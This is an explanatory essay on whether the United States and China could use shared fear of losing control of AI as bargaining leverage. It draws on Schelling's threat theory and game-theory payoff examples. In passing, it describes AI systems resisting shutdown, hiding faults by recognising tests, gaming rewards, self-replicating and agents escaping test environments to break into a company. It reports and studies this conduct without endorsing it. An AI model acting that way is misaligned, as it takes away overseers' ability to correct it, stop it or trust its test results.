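# Using AI safety concern as leverage between the United States and China

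## What using safety concern as leverage means

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete to build the most capable systems and sell them abroad, and the US government restricts which processors Chinese developers can buy. Leaders of both countries also say publicly that humans must stay in charge of AI. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for joint work to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

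Some strategists think that if the US and Chinese governments both fear losing control of advanced AI, one might use that fear to get the other to slow down. Critics answer that the fear becomes less believable when used this way, that the attempt can speed up the race, and that each side may start withholding safety work to win concessions. The idea's value depends on whether any way of using the fear can bring about an actual slowdown, and on how each way would affect safety if it failed.

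### The terms

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Both conditions must hold, so if a system misbehaves and its operators switch it off, they have not lost control of it. The first condition concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment also refers to the research on how to do this.

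*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why alignment is difficult. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, using rewards that imperfectly represent what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good aims, because many different aims can produce the same behaviour, and the most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes act differently during it. A sufficiently capable system also has a reason to prevent shutdown, even if it has no hostility towards people, because it cannot reach its goal, whatever that is, once it is switched off.

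It is unclear how likely any of this is. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human existence or that they pose none.

Diplomats often discuss loss of control together with misuse, such as a terrorist group getting an obedient model to design a pathogen, but governments will seek different concessions for each danger. A government worried about misuse will want limits on who can obtain a model, while one worried about loss of control will want limits on what laboratories build.

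Leverage is the ability to change another state's behaviour by changing what it believes, gains or loses. A bargaining chip is something a state builds, keeps or withholds mainly to trade away for a concession. A missile programme can serve as one and so, in principle, can a safety technique that a laboratory keeps secret. Linkage means making progress on one issue, such as AI safety, depend on progress on another, such as tariffs. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) opposes both uses of AI safety, writing that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips" and asking negotiators to insulate safety talks from the economic contest.

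### Rivals with something in common

The standard account of why competitors can bargain over a danger comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argues that opponents rarely have completely opposed interests. They would in a war of extermination, but not in other wars. In most conflicts, some outcomes are worse for both parties. Winning then means doing well by one's own values, which a state can achieve by avoiding mutual damage, whether or not it ends up ahead of its adversary. Schelling compares this to a labour dispute, in which a successful strike does not ruin the employer and may never take place, because both the union and the employer would rather settle.

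In a preface he added to his book in 1980, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but until he read the book he had not realised that they could be inseparable parts of one structure.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) doubt that AI policy can separate capabilities from safety, since the two are "deeply intertwined" in practice. A pause in development, for example, lowers a risk that both countries face, but it also freezes the gap between them, which suits the leader better than the follower. Even if the two governments agreed entirely about the danger, they would still have to argue over what each should give up.

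### One finding, four uses

Suppose a laboratory in California is testing its newest model before release. Engineers give the model a long task and order it to stop halfway. In some runs, the model disables the shutdown command and continues. After a patch, the model no longer does this in tests, but the engineers cannot tell whether they have fixed the problem or taught the model to recognise a test. They inform the White House. This example is invented, but AI agents at real laboratories did escape their test environments in 2026. Washington can now use the finding in its dealings with Beijing in four ways.

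The gentlest form of leverage is persuasion, which means showing the rival that the danger threatens it too. Washington hands over the test method and the logs, answers questions and asks for nothing in return. For this to work, Beijing has to believe that the finding is genuine and that the fault comes from the way everyone trains such models, so Chinese models will develop it too. Beijing then has to act on its own, by running the test at home and holding back any model that fails.

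The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, recommended much the same for talks planned for September 2026. It proposed opening with a technical briefing on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and letting the Chinese side ask questions. But the think tank also suspects that Chinese leaders expect an uncontrollable model to come from an American laboratory under pressure from investors, and believe they have their own companies under control. That is a reason for caution, because a briefing could reinforce this view and leave Beijing more frightened without slowing its own AI development.

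Even so, the logs would remain useful to Chinese engineers. In a July analysis, Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks improving safety work in each country well above getting both countries to do the same things. By that standard, a briefing can still do some good even if it slows nobody down.

Conditional restraint is an offer to slow or limit AI development if and only if the rival does the same. For example, Washington might propose that a Californian laboratory postpone its next training run for six months, provided that Chinese laboratories postpone theirs. To accept, Beijing would have to believe that a joint delay would leave it better off than a race, and that the Americans would really stop.

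*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a formal model from May 2026, examines whether a joint delay is worthwhile. It compares a state's payoffs from racing and from a moratorium, given the state's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty it faces. The key variable is how harmful the state believes losing control would be. The more harmful it believes this to be, the more likely it is that a mutual halt serves its own interest. The model cannot establish whether the other side would stop. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said of a pause in September 2026. A Chinese official could say the same about the Americans, so if an offer to pause fails, each government has a public reason to continue.

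In an exchange, one side offers safety concessions and the other offers something different, such as chips, tariff cuts or status. For example, Washington could let Chinese companies buy better processors if Beijing makes them pass the shutdown test before they release a model. Beijing can agree to this without believing the finding, as long as it believes that Washington wants the concession and will give something in return. Washington's own fear gives Beijing leverage here, and a government that shows more alarm can expect to give up more.

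Carnegie Endowment (2026), published in May, calls this kind of deal "chips for safety". It also describes the two governments' 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks and the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, gives a similar account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Both accounts are American, and a Chinese participant might remember the meeting differently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a grand bargain "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A failed exchange can also give China's government a reason to hold back the shutdown test until Washington makes concessions,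 even though Chinese companies might otherwise have adopted it for their own protection.

The harshest use is a threat, in which one side lets the shared danger grow so that the other yields first. For example, Washington could let an AI laboratory keep developing a stronger model and say that it will slow the work only after Beijing accepts its terms. For the threat to succeed, Beijing must believe that the danger is real, that Washington will not back down, and that accepting the terms will reduce the danger, and it must then decide to accept them.

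McGuire discusses a similar but passive policy, which is to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis that could change Chinese thinking. He rejects it as a gamble on a disaster. If the threat fails, the stronger model will exist and nobody will have solved the shutdown problem.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Whoever makes an ordinary threat keeps control of it. For example, US chip controls restrict China's access to advanced AI processors and the machines that make them. Washington can tighten these controls, or relax them if Beijing complies. Just before the November 2026 talks, it tightened them with a rule on remote access to US processors, which the Los Angeles Times describes in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

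McGuire wants to use the controls to widen the American lead until Beijing sees US AI as a profound risk to its security. Beijing would then fear an American system that works as ordered. If a system escaped control, neither government could call it off in return for good behaviour.

Schelling studied threats whose outcome the threatener only partly controls. In his best-known illustration, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver cannot make this threat without starting to carry it out, so for a short time both run a real risk of dying. The threat can work because the risk is moderate at first and the driver can slow down as soon as the hitchhiker complies. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the hitchhiker would know that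 the driver had no usable threat.

Schelling also put the conditions into algebra. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the rival complies, and the rival gains 1 if it holds out safely. In a disaster, the rival loses X and the threatener loses Y. If the rival holds out, disaster follows with probability π, so holding out is worth (1 − π) − πX to the rival. Complying is worth zero, so the rival does better by complying only when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If X is 9, for example, the threatener must create a risk of disaster greater than one in ten.

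The disaster may also happen if the rival complies. Schelling sets the probability of that at aπ, where a measures how much of the risk remains after compliance. The threatener's expected gain is then (1 − aπ) − aπY, which is positive only when π is less than 1/[a(1 + Y)]. Both conditions can hold only if a is smaller than (1 + X)/(1 + Y). If the disaster would harm both sides equally, a must be below 1, and the closer it is to 1, the less the threatener can expect to gain.

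For the driver, a is small because the danger passes once he lifts his foot. But if Beijing yields and halts its laboratories while the Californian one keeps working, a is large, because the model that evades shutdown is still running and much of the risk remains. Beijing also has less reason to yield, since yielding would make it little safer, and Schelling's formula leaves this out. Washington could fix both problems only by promising to stop its own laboratory once Beijing yielded, which is close to conditional restraint. Schelling argues similarly that a threat of massive nuclear destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise not to destroy him if he complies.

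The driver also has a speedometer, but nobody can read the risk, π, off an AI model, and two governments may estimate it very differently. A year without a disaster does not show that the risk is low, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang imagine officials who accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse, and they call the result "global Russian roulette". Those officials would not think of themselves as threatening anyone, but Schelling allowed that a threat of this kind may exist whether or not the people who create it realise it.

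### Washington or Beijing

The laboratory in the example could just as well be in Shenzhen, and the government with the finding could be China's. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem, so each has a motive to make the other slow down. Chinese state media have already used American incidents in this way. In one post, the state broadcaster CCTV asked whether Washington should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before it asks China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress reads the post as a signal of China's conditions for the September talks.

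A Chinese negotiator would also have to work on Trump's fear of losing the lead. In a November 2026 interview quoted in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," but added that he did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position".

Washington, however, has more evidence to cite when it warns about what AI systems do. American laboratories have published accounts of their own failures, while Chinese ones, Chan told AFP, are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". But Beijing can cite the same accounts as proof that the danger comes from the United States.

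## Finding out whether each government shares the fear

A negotiator who wants to use the fear of losing control of AI as leverage must first find out whether the other government shares that fear. A government that mainly fears misuse may sound just as worried.

Leaders' public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but a leader who does not fear AI may still have good reasons to sound afraid. The value of a statement depends on how much more often a worried government would make it than an unworried one. Suppose an American adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that Chinese leaders seriously fear losing control of AI. If worried leaders would call for human control 95% of the time and unworried ones 80% of the time, hearing the call should raise her estimate only to 34%.

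Suppose China's government stops an important AI project on safety grounds. This would be a costly signal, meaning an act that a state or company would avoid unless it meant what it says. If worried leaders would do this 20% of the time and unworried ones 2%, her estimate should jump to 81%. If no project stops, it should fall only to 26%, since even worried leaders would usually carry on. The percentages are made up, but they show why she should give little weight to speeches or to the absence of dramatic action.

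### Xi's own words

Xi sets the party's line, so his statements matter more than anyone else's in China. In April 2025 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party. It was their first on the subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre. Xi stressed that China needed to achieve superiority in AI, improve its own chips and software, and use AI to speed up scientific research. He also asked for laws, ethical guidelines, and systems for technical monitoring, risk assessment and emergency response, according to China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments*.

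He was addressing his own officials, so he had less reason to posture than he would with a visiting president. But his instructions fit several dangers. An emergency-response system would be as useful after a cyberattack or a panic started by a fake video as it would be if a model escaped its operators. The vocabulary is also ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese technology policy has often used "controllable" to describe equipment that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, regardless of whether it obeys its operator.

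By 2026 Xi's public wording was more pointed. That summer he said that AI should be "always under human control" and asked for early-warning systems as well as monitoring, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He used almost the same phrase with Trump in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency's account of that meeting, has one sentence on AI, after narcotics, illegal immigrants and online fraud and before Taiwan. The foreign ministry's account does not describe a specific safety mechanism either, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out.

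A call for human control suggests a fear of losing control more directly than a call for monitoring does, but it doesn't show whether Xi fears a system that nobody can stop or one that officials have failed to supervise.

Xi might also use the phrase if he feared neither. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the Politburo session, one contributor connects Xi's description of AI as a possible "global public good" with China's growing support for developing countries, which includes technical help and advice on governance. Talk of human control suits a government that wants to help write the world's rules, especially while an American president is rejecting such rules. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. His calls for human control are therefore only weak evidence that he shares the fear.

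### Party documents and binding rules

The party's decisions are better evidence than most speeches because officials' careers depend partly on carrying out those decisions. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually deals with economic reform, and called for an oversight system for AI safety. The instruction appears in a passage on public safety, near others on workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The party evidently thinks AI can cause accidents, but the passage does not specify which kinds.

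For a description of loss of control, an adviser has to turn to a lower-level document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee on cybersecurity published in September 2024. The framework lists among future dangers an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. A revision in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. But the framework also describes losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a fear of misuse. An American who finds "loss of control" in a Chinese document therefore has to check whether it refers to AI escaping human control or to dangerous knowledge reaching people who might misuse it. The framework is only guidance, so a company that ignores it does not break the law.

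China's binding AI rules started from a different worry, that the technology would disrupt the state's existing information controls. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the country has introduced the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world in the past four years. The early ones dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online. Regulators built a system of mandatory registration and testing for these rules, then used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots. They are now working on safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

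A test of whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects would not catch the invented model that disables its shutdown command, and neither would a labelling rule. So Beijing has most clearly been willing to burden its own companies to counter threats to the party's control of information. Rules on agents could change this if they require operators to prove that they can stop an agent mid-task.

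If Chinese leaders did come to fear losing control of AI, they could add a shutdown test to the registration procedure that companies already follow, without first setting up a new regulator.

### What Chinese researchers test for

Research on the safety of the most advanced models is long established in the United States and relatively new in China, according to Sheehan. Some of the Chinese research deals directly with loss of control. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an openly available model from Meta had made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from the Chinese company Alibaba had done so in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the result shows that they can copy themselves, but not whether they would do so unprompted. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of many models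 for self-replication, deception, and misuse such as help with biological weapons. It reported that none had crossed its red lines.

These researchers separate loss of control from misuse much more clearly than Chinese politicians do. Their work is good evidence that Chinese scientists take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence about the Politburo, which may never have discussed it. A report that no model has crossed a red line could even reassure officials.

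Scholars who write about relations with the United States tend to have other dangers in mind, if Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University is typical. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she discusses cyberattacks, biological knowledge that could help an attacker, and the growing power of non-state groups. She gives the most space to accidents that look deliberate. A malfunctioning system could look like a coordinated attack, and because AI systems act quickly, the other government would have little time to find out whether it was really under attack.

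That danger is real, but it differs from loss of control because a crisis could follow even if operators switched the system off within minutes. The remedies also differ. Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises on system failures and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a safety channel. Such a channel could address much of her concern without delaying any models.

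### Whether there is a race to slow

Leaders who feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would presumably hesitate to build it. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to build it, at least in public. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these actors probably believe the story but others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from a technology industry that benefits from competitive policies.

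Other evidence points the same way. According to a contributor to DigiChina, China's government concentrated on market reform and wider access to computing power and data after ChatGPT appeared. It did not put its main resources behind a few chosen companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

Bessent, who is not soft on China, has supplied further evidence. He spoke of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced processor that Chinese companies can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that put speed above everything else would probably want its companies to buy every H200 they could get. But Chinese companies can also rent processors in overseas data centres,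 so low orders do not show that they are doing without them.

Evidence on the other side is easy to find. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), a report on the Politburo session in the state newspaper China Daily, ran under a line about gaining "first-mover advantage". Business Recorder reported that Xi told the session China must "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts" and promised support through government procurement, research and the training of skilled workers. Even Sheehan, who wants the two governments to talk, describes an accelerating race to build the most powerful systems first. The notes to Rendall and colleagues' own paper cite an NBC News report from October 2025 on Chinese talk of superintelligence.

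Much of this disagreement is about what the race is for. Xi told the Politburo to prioritise practical applications, meaning the use of AI across the economy. A country can compete fiercely over applications and chips without trying to build superintelligence. So the claim by Rendall and colleagues is narrower than it may sound, and it is reasonable on the public evidence.

A government that lacks the processors to build superintelligence may look, from outside, much like one that is afraid to build it. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, so if China isn't building superintelligence, that is not evidence of fear.

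If China is not racing to superintelligence, Beijing could easily accept an American offer of conditional restraint, because it would be giving up something it is not pursuing. Washington would gain some protection against a Chinese race later on. But American laboratories would have to give up real plans, and their defenders in Washington would soon point that out. Limits on the use of AI agents would create the opposite problem, because they would interfere with something Xi wants, and he would need to be much more frightened to agree to them.

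The attempt can also backfire. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. They quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Chinese officials who read such statements learn that their rival thinks superintelligence is worth having. Xiao adds that talk of a race leads each government to see the other's precautions as strategic moves. A Chinese official could then easily take a proposed joint pause as a plan to hold China back. An American negotiator would do better to talk about failures in the kinds of model that both countries already use than to accuse Beijing of secretly racing to build superintelligence.

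Washington has not acted like a government set on winning at any cost. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing H200 sales under certain conditions. After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept none going at all, but added that China could make its own.

### What Washington fears

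Trump's position has moved quickly. On 24 September 2026, as he prepared to meet Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

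A day later, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He said the problem with the technology, which he likes to call "super intelligence", was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. It also mentions that growing technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so he had a domestic reason to sound careful.

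These remarks are more consistent than they seem. Two presidents can agree on guardrails without an international regulator, and such a regulator may be most of what Trump means by "globalist". But he also ruled out anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which would include a limit on how fast American laboratories develop it. In September he had already played down calls for a slowdown at home. It is also hard to tell what he fears. "Too super" could refer to a system that people cannot control, but "bad elements" could refer to almost anything.

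Bessent has been more precise, but about a different danger. He explained the presidents' understanding on military decisions by saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", a rule that limits what commanders may delegate to a machine. A model that disables its shutdown command takes control that nobody delegated to it, and it could do so in a laboratory with no connection to an army.

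The understanding between the presidents is limited even on its own subject. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Officers would then still approve each strike but have little control over the decision.

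Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people are using in cyberattacks, is for American laboratories to keep their lead. He fears misuse, and his remedy is to develop AI faster. A Chinese adviser who listened only to Bessent would conclude that Washington worries about Chinese AI but not much about its own.

The staffing record partly supports that conclusion. Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They cite its drive in early 2025 to dismiss probationary government employees, who included most of the federal staff working on AI, some of them on safety. But this happened more than a year before AI agents from OpenAI broke into websites, and officials may have changed their minds since then.

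### American fear as Chinese leverage

Fear of losing control is much easier to find outside the administration. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Wang was also one of the three writers who had described officials gambling on "global Russian roulette". The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports.

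Beijing could therefore use American fear as Washington hopes to use Chinese fear, and would start with better information. Americans who fear losing control of AI say so publicly and in detail, while an American analyst must infer Chinese fears from summaries of party meetings. A Chinese negotiator could quote Wang to Trump's officials and ask why they let Meta continue.

The Americans most afraid of AI do not make the decisions. Ansari cannot impose a pause by herself, and support from Beijing could hurt her case, because opponents already argue that a pause would help China. Trump can restrict American laboratories, but he has said he will not let anyone stifle the technology. Beijing might be able to use American fear to win a public statement or a concession on another subject, but that fear is unlikely to slow an American laboratory until the president shares it.

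Trump's announcement gives Xi a smaller opening. Trump promised joint guardrails without giving details, and he needs Xi's help to work them out. Xi could offer wording that requires no concession from China, or he could ask for something in return. Chinese state media did not link AI cooperation to such a request after Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) covers Xi's sentence on AI and China's objection to the new US chip rule, but treats the chip rule as a trade dispute.

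### What would count as evidence of belief

Sheehan says that Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". He thinks a long technical conversation reveals more, because it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about the risk. An American could ask how Chinese laboratories test for a model that evades its operators, what result would make them hold back a release, and who has the authority to order that. An official who has only memorised a phrase about human control will struggle to answer. Chinese officials can ask the same questions in Washington, where the answers might embarrass the Americans. Sheehan accepts that understanding a danger does not guarantee action, and he would combine what the talks reveal with an analysis of each side's interests.

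Budgets are harder to fake than talk, especially in China, where advanced processors are scarce. A laboratory that uses a large share of them for safety tests has fewer left to train its next model. But outsiders would need to know what the money and processors are for. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a budget for "AI safety" could pay for content filters or defence against foreign hackers. In the United States, a simple measure is whether the government rebuilds the expert staff it tried to dismiss in 2025.

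A binding rule is good evidence that a government shares the fear if the rule would catch a model that evades shutdown and if regulators enforce it against a company they would rather see succeed. China's coming safeguards for agents are the first thing to check. The joint guardrails will be evidence that the American government shares the fear if they turn into duties for American laboratories, but evidence of a different fear if they apply only to soldiers.

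A halted project would be the strongest evidence of fear, but also the easiest to misread. A Chinese laboratory may stop training a model because it has run out of processors, and an American one because of a lawsuit or a scandal. A government that is afraid might stop a project in secret, which would make the world safer without revealing its fear to its rival. One that stops a project publicly in the week before a summit may only want something to trade. A halt would be most convincing if no talks were due, if it gave the rival a chance to get ahead, and if it came with enough technical detail for the rival's engineers to look for the same fault in their own models.

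## Working out when a shared danger changes the choice to race

A government can fear losing control of AI and still race to build it, because its choice also depends on what it hopes to win, how bad it thinks losing the race would be, and what it expects its rival to do. An adviser can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to combine these factors and estimate how much fear would be enough to change the government's choice.

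### Dilemmas and trust

In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Many Americans who favour racing see AI this way. In their view, each government would most like to race alone and least like to hold back alone, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Each has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because the other would gain by breaking it.

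In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to restrain itself, and racing if it does not. The usual illustration is two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, though either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so each hunter does best to stay unless he expects his partner to leave. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

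Rendall and colleagues cite a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose Washington builds a huge data centre because it is afraid of falling behind. Beijing sees the data centre but not the motive, and builds its own, which Washington takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither government wants dominance. AI makes the problem worse because both governments could believe at the same time that they were behind. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

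### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two governments each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The numbers here are invented, only to show how the reasoning works. A government gains 100 if it wins and loses 50 if the other wins. If both hold back, each gains 30. If people lose control of AI, each government loses 1,000, whichever of them built the system.

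Let p be the chance of this catastrophe if both governments race. If only one races, the chance is 0.8p, assuming one hurried programme is nearly as dangerous as two. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time. A government that races alone wins unless the catastrophe happens.

If a government's rival holds back, the government gets 30 by holding back too. If it races instead, it gets 100 with probability 1 − 0.8p and loses 1,000 with probability 0.8p, which averages 100 − 880p. Racing is better on average only when p is below 70/880, or about 8%.

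Now suppose the rival races. A government that also races can expect 25 if there is no catastrophe, halfway between 100 and −50, so its average is 25 − 1,025p. If it holds back, it loses 50 or suffers the catastrophe, for an average of −50 − 760p. Racing is better when p is below 75/265, or about 28%.

| What the two governments do | Average result for this government | If p is 3% | If p is 20% | If p is 40% |
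|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| It races alone | 100 − 880p | 74 | −76 | −252 |
| Both race | 25 − 1,025p | −6 | −180 | −385 |
| It holds back alone | −50 − 760p | −73 | −202 | −354 |

Below 8%, racing is best whatever the rival does, and the governments face a prisoner's dilemma. From 8% to 28%, they play an assurance game, where each does best to hold back if the other does. Above 28%, holding back is best even if the rival races, because a second racer would add more danger than its chance of winning is worth.

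A government can become more worried about a shared danger and still choose to race. If its estimate of the danger rises from 1% to 7%, it still races. A rise from 7% to 9% would matter more, because it would make a trusted rival's offer of conditional restraint worth accepting.

Within the assurance range, more fear reduces how much trust a government needs. A government that holds back instead of racing gains 880p − 70 if its rival also holds back and loses 75 − 265p if its rival races. When p is 10%, it should therefore hold back only if it sees at least a 73% chance that its rival will do the same. When p is 20%, a 17% chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument with their own illustrative payoffs, in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. On those figures, a state should hold back if it sees better than a one-in-nine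 chance that its rival will. They conclude that compliance checks could be far from perfect and still support a deal.

That reasoning requires both governments to be frightened. Suppose Washington puts p at 20% and Beijing puts it at 3%. Beijing does best by racing, whatever Washington does. Washington would hold back if it expected Beijing to do the same, but it can work out that Beijing will race. Washington then expects racing too (−180) to be slightly less bad than being left behind (−202). Both therefore race, and they would also race if their estimates were swapped.

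Even by its own estimate, Beijing would do better under mutual restraint (30) than in this race (−6). But it could get 74 by racing while Washington kept its word, so it would break any agreement if it could do so undetected. Washington could try to make up the difference of 44 with concessions on other issues. It values an agreement at 210 more than a mutual race, so it might concede a good deal more than 44, which gives the less fearful government bargaining power.

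### When a warning raises the prize

An American official who wants to frighten Beijing has to describe what the newest systems can do. Chinese officials may then conclude that such systems are dangerous but also worth having.

Suppose the value of winning rises from 100 to 300 and everything else stays the same. Racing against a rival that holds back now gives 300 − 1,040p, which is better than the 30 from also holding back if p is below about 26%, up from 8%. If both race, each can expect 125 − 1,125p, which is better than holding back alone if p is below about 48%, up from 28%. At 20%, where each government would previously have held back if it trusted the other, racing is again best whatever the other does.

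So a warning can be fully believed and still backfire. Suppose Beijing starts with p at 10% and the prize at 100, and would hold back if it trusted Washington. American briefers then show Chinese officials how a group of AI agents broke into a company's computers, and the officials go home believing that p is 20% and the prize is 300. Although their estimate of the danger has doubled, they are no longer interested in a deal that depends on trust. With p at 20%, any prize above about 226 would have had the same effect.

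A Chinese official trying to frighten Trump would have a similar problem. Trump has already said that whoever wins AI wins, so he probably already values the prize highly. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A foreign government could read this as a reason for alarm, a description of the prize, or both.

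A warning can also remove doubt about whether the technology will work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and calculates how harmful a catastrophe must be before states pause. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, its formulas imply that each will race whatever the other does if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Each will pause whatever the other does only if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. If the measure of uncertainty doubles, those thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts it can win has less reason to take the risk.

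The atomic bomb offers a historical parallel. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission at the time. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and by 1944 US spending on the project had reached 0.4% of national output. The project's managers went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The parallel is imperfect, since the war would explain much of the spending and calculations had shown that igniting the atmosphere was improbable. But confidence that the weapon would work did not slow the project.

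Katzke and Futerman would object to tripling the prize while leaving the danger unchanged, because they argue that the two rise together. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's army would threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. To give its owner a decisive lead, it would also have to improve very quickly, and control is most likely to fail during rapid improvement. A rival might start a war to stop the project, and whoever controlled the finished system could use it to seize power at home. Anyone who accepts these arguments should raise p along with the prize, and in the example p needs to exceed only 26% to restore the assurance game.

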